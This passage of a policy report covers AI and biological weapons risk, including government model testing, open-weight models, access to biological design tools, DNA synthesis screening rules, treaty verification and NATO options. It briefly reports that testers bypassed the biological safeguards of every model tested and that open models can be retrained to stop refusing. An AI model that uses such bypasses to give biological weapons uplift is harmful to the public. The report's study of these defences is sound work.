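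Defence bodies already take part in testing. In 2024 the American centre, under its earlier name, set up a testing group with the Pentagon and the national laboratories. The British institute works with Dstl. A company's biologists can tell whether a model's answer is accurate, but a government scientist with a security clearance may also know that the answer solves a problem that once delayed a foreign weapons programme. The scientist can then ask the company to block such answers without explaining why.

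In December 2025 the British institute reported that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested. Bypassing the safeguards against biological misuse took about ten minutes on one model, but more than seven hours on another released six months later. Such safeguards can stop casual users and slow down experts, but governments should not assume that they will stop a patient expert.

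The European Union has gone further with its AI Act, a law that since August 2025 has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The accompanying code of practice includes biological weapons among these risks. The act exempts AI that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes, so a defence ministry's own model would need a separate check.

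The Federation of American Scientists proposes a government team that can quickly measure uplift, meaning how much AI models add to a user's ability to cause biological harm, and repeat its tests as models change. Specialists at its meeting wanted testers to examine whole systems, because a language model connected to design software and an automated laboratory can do more than the model alone. They also suggested publishing general findings while sharing sensitive details through protected channels. Participants in RAND's workshop proposed safe, controlled places for testing, which defence laboratories could provide.

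A more ambitious proposal from the Belfer Center, a Harvard research centre, would have the US government define the safety results it wants and license private auditors to enforce them, using technical standards from NIST or CAISI. The government would later extend the system abroad through treaties and shared standards. Private auditors could probably expand faster than a government institute, but auditors that depend on developers for their fees might be lenient, so officials would have to check them too. No government has adopted the plan.

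### Models that anyone can download

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can run the model on their own computers and retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The developer cannot see what users ask and cannot recall the copies. Testing before release matters even more for an open model, because the developer cannot reliably fix a weakness afterwards.

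Open models are also useful for defence. A military laboratory can run one on a classified network without revealing its questions to a company, and a small country can adapt one without paying to build its own. A blanket ban on open models would remove these benefits. Developers could instead leave the most dangerous data out of training, give vetted scientists early access, or withhold only the few models that fail an agreed test.

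None of this binds a developer in a country that rejects the rules, and OpenAI's tests suggest that leading Chinese open models already lack such protections. Governments therefore have to plan for some hostile users who have a capable model without safeguards. Those users would still need materials, usually including DNA, which is one reason to put more effort into screening DNA synthesis orders than into perfecting models' refusals.

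### Access to biological design tools

Under managed access, a developer decides who may use a tool and how. A low-risk tool might be open to anyone, while users of a more powerful one might have to verify their name and institution. The riskiest tools could run only on the developer's computers, which would log users' requests. The Federation of American Scientists suggests tiers like these, combined with monitoring for unusual behaviour. OpenAI's trusted-access programme for its life science model works similarly.

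Few other tools have such protection. In 2025, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and RAND Europe assessed 57 advanced biological AI tools and judged that 13 needed the most urgent attention. About three-fifths of those were fully open. University scientists build many design tools, and they often have good scientific reasons to share their code and no staff to vet users.

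NTI brought specialists together in Cambridge, England, to plan pilot projects for safeguarding design tools, and the specialists supported NTI's plan for an international forum on AI and biology. At a later meeting in Amsterdam, according to NTI (2025), participants still found few safeguards available and proposed a "sandbox", a controlled setting where developers could test them. Both efforts are useful groundwork, but neither gives anyone authority over the tools.

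Defence research agencies could make faster progress in controlling the tools they fund. A grant could require scientists to assess the risk of misuse before publication, and could pay for a secure server if the assessment shows one is necessary. This would spare a small university team the cost of vetting users. It would not affect tools that scientists build with other money or have already released.

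### Screening DNA orders

Suppliers screen orders at the point where a digital design becomes a physical object. When a customer orders a piece of DNA or RNA, the supplier checks who the customer is, and its software compares the order with "sequences of concern", which are associated with dangerous pathogens or toxins. If the software finds a match, staff ask what the customer needs the order for, then fill it, refuse it or report it.

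*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces nucleic acid screening to 2002, when scientists made a virus from synthetic DNA. A few years later, private groups developed screening software for voluntary use. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* records the next major step, an American rule that federally funded life scientists buy synthetic nucleic acids only from suppliers that follow certain standards.

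President Trump's overdue replacement for that rule appeared on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers, machines that print DNA in the user's own laboratory, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must:

- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, with software that NIST has verified;
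- verify their customers;
- report flagged orders;
- keep records for at least eight years.

A new benchtop machine must run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test suppliers' checks by trying to defeat them. Under the earlier framework, suppliers largely vouched for themselves. A scientist who violates the policy can lose federal funding immediately and for up to five years, and the violation may count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

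Specialists welcomed the policy but found gaps, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report based on coverage in Science. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do a large amount of work in a short time. Kevin Esvelt pointed out that the requirement does not cover shorter pieces of DNA or privately funded customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy does not cover benchtop machines already in use, although it encourages manufacturers to buy them back.

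The largest gap is in sales to privately funded customers, because a supplier that serves only them has little reason to pay for screening. Major American DNA manufacturers want a law that covers the whole market, partly because companies that screen carefully now compete with others that do not. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter in favour of such a law. The signatories include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, who would gain from a control that burdens a different industry. The manufacturers' support is more persuasive because they would bear the cost.

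AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes a Senate bill from Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. The bill would make gene synthesis screening mandatory for every company that sells to American customers, with audits and tests that try to defeat the checks. A House bill, introduced on 31 August, was still in committee according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Both bills will lapse if they do not pass before this Congress ends in early January. NTI wants the sponsors to merge their proposals and pass a law early in the next Congress, with rules from the Commerce Department within a year.

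Britain has only voluntary screening guidance, issued in 2024. Big Think, an online magazine, reports that the government has said it will pursue mandatory screening if necessary. The EU's proposed Biotech Act would create screening safeguards across the Union, but it is not yet law. Euronews' *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive* (2026) reported that ministers agreed their position on a related directive in June 2026. That directive deals with genetically modified microbes and organ processing, so the agreement did not settle the screening rules.

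Suppliers also have to update their screening software as AI advances. In 2025 a Microsoft-led study found a weakness in widely used screening software, and suppliers largely repaired it. NTI wants NIST to include AI-designed sequences in its tests. Government testers could also privately share any new weakness with suppliers before an attacker finds it.

### How much screening is enough?

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out goals for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity projects. The goals are for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, for 90% to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests, and for DNA to remain cheap and easy for legitimate customers to obtain.

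Screening could deter hostile buyers even if some suppliers do not do it. Suppose, as a simplified example, that 80% of suppliers screen orders and each of these has a 90% chance of recognising a dangerous one. A buyer who picks a supplier at random has a 72% chance of being caught (0.8 × 0.9). A buyer who tries three suppliers independently has about a 98% chance of being caught at least once.

The calculation fails if the buyer knows which suppliers don't screen. Monrad and colleagues therefore want policies that leave hostile buyers unsure which suppliers screen. This is hard to combine with the new American system, because scientists need to know which suppliers the government has certified. A screening law covering every supplier would largely remove the conflict.

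IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, the strategy behind the goals, argues that synthetic DNA is the best place to intervene because almost every route to an engineered pandemic depends on it and a few companies dominate complex orders. Gronvall, who is more cautious, told *Science* that people can alter DNA in many ways without having it made from scratch, and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness as well. Her point weakens the case for relying on screening alone, but it is not a reason to abandon screening.

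### AI and checks on states

DNA screening would do little against a government that can make its own DNA, and the BWC has no inspectors to check whether such a government is complying. On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the treaty by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust" (The Washington Times, 2025).

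The proposal was a surprise because Washington had opposed verification mechanisms for more than two decades, as *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a post on the arms control blog The Trench, notes. The post also criticises the speech as lacking substance. Trump did not explain what data the system would examine, who would run it or what would happen if it raised an alarm. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, argues that treaty members should spend less time analysing the details and more using the political opening. NTI also welcomed the idea, citing its own use of machine learning against nuclear proliferation.

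AI could plausibly help check treaty compliance by comparing a state's annual declaration with scientific papers, purchases and satellite images, and flagging a laboratory that the state had failed to mention. A person would then have to ask the government about it. But software cannot show what is happening inside a closed building, and there would be less data on a country that publishes little than on an open one, so an AI system could easily generate more questions about Germany than about North Korea.

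States would also have to trust the system. DiEuliis and colleagues, the National Defense University writers, expect some to resist because they fear spying, want control of their own data or cannot tell how the AI reaches its conclusions. Their own recommendations combine national measures with new international rules:

1. Defence bodies should develop AI that recognises engineered organisms and hostile biological designs.
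2. Intelligence agencies should combine biological evidence with intercepted communications, computer forensics and records of supply chains.
3. Armed forces should use simulations and war games to prepare for opponents who evade or corrupt disease surveillance.
4. Governments should strengthen the BWC with rules on responsible AI, better oversight of DNA synthesis, standards for restricting high-risk models, and enforceable responses to violations.

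A country can start on the first three by itself. The fourth is much harder, because states that have never agreed on inspections would have to agree on penalties. DiEuliis and colleagues do not explain how to overcome that disagreement.

The treaty talks are moving more slowly than the technology. NTI reports that smaller groups at the August 2026 session made progress on a mechanism to review science and technology, including how often it would report to members. Members still disagreed about transfers. Some wanted easier access to materials and knowledge for peaceful use, while others defended their right to refuse exports.

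The last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told delegates that the treaty had no permanent body to assess new science. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports that the planned recommendations include a science mechanism and measures for cooperation, and that a path towards stronger verification is also under discussion. Guterres asked delegates to reach consensus that week. Even if they do, the 2027 review conference still has to adopt the recommendations.

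Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, calls proposals for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons "disconnected from reality". That is a fair warning about ambitious new treaties, but a small scientific body would be more modest and could at least give members a shared account of what AI can do before they debate what to ban.

### Broad oversight or narrow controls

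Broad oversight applies the same duty to every model, tool or order in a category, while narrow controls cover only the capabilities that seem most dangerous. Narrow controls burden honest scientists less, but they require regulators to know in advance which capabilities are dangerous. Officials are less likely to miss something new under broad oversight, though they may spend most of their time reviewing harmless work.

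Whether rules should be broad or narrow depends on what they control. Broad rules suit DNA synthesis, because software can check an ordinary order quickly and a hostile customer will look for any supplier that does not check. Most training data and design tools pose little danger, so narrow rules suit them better. For example, a protein model for improving laundry enzymes does not need the same protection as one that can predict how a pathogen will behave.

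General-purpose models need broad testing but narrow restrictions. Testers have to examine all the most capable models, since nobody can be sure beforehand which have dangerous skills, but companies can then restrict a small range of biological requests rather than all of biology. RAND's "if-then" rules fit this approach because a test result would trigger the restriction, rather than a model's size or reputation. Governments would have to revise the tests often to keep narrow rules from becoming outdated as new models are released.

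### Could controls weaken biodefence?

Scientists who develop vaccines and detectors work with the same pathogens, data and methods that these controls restrict. A model that refuses questions about a virus may also refuse to help someone developing a treatment for it. Screening can delay a laboratory's order during an outbreak, and Esvelt expects the new American policy to create a great deal of work for institutional biosafety officers. A hostile state can use its own models and suppliers, so critics can reasonably argue that strict controls would slow defenders more than their most capable opponents.

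Supporters can reply that the controls aim mainly at individuals and small groups, who cannot build a national laboratory, and that vetted defenders can have wider access. Companies can correct safeguards that are too strict, as Anthropic did when it loosened its biological restrictions in August 2026. Suppliers could also approve trusted laboratories in advance, so urgent orders would not wait for a first identity check.

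These replies work better for large institutions than for small ones. The Pentagon can negotiate access to an American model, but a start-up in Estonia may not know whom to ask or may fail a test written for American universities. AI companies could publish their criteria, set a deadline for decisions and allow appeals. Governments could also record how many legitimate requests and orders the controls delay, and for how long.

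Secret research needs separate arrangements, because a defence laboratory testing its detectors may not want to send a classified sequence to a commercial screening service. The exception for offline use in the American policy could help if it lets an approved machine screen orders inside a secure building. Someone outside the project should still review its records, because the exception could otherwise hide the work that most needs checking.

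### What NATO could add

NATO could attach conditions to its funding, although it could not license AI models or force DNA suppliers to screen orders. DIANA, the Science for Peace and Security Programme and NATO's research projects could require participants to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen. The NATO Innovation Fund could ask the same of companies before it invests. Members could put matching terms in defence contracts so that suppliers would not face different rules in each country.

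There appears to be no public proposal for NATO to use purchasing rules or standards to promote DNA synthesis screening. The closest proposals are for national or wider international action. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) recommends using US federal purchasing rules and aligning screening with international ISO standards. It argues that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep access to the American market, even without a diplomatic agreement. Similar purchasing rules in other Allied countries would strengthen that incentive, especially for European suppliers with few American customers.

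Shared test standards would be harder to arrange but possibly more valuable. Britain and the United States have experienced model testers, but many Allies have none. If members agreed on how to test a biological AI model or a screening program, a smaller country could use an ally's results without repeating the work. The countries running the tests could keep the most sensitive questions secret and share only the methods, scores and main weaknesses. That would reduce the risk of a leak, but other governments would need enough expertise to judge whether the scores were meaningful.

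A few NATO governments can already start a joint research project without waiting for all 32 members. Britain, the United States and two or three smaller Allies could run the same test on one design tool and compare their results. If they disagreed about whether the tool was dangerous, they would learn what a common standard had to settle before NATO tried to write one.
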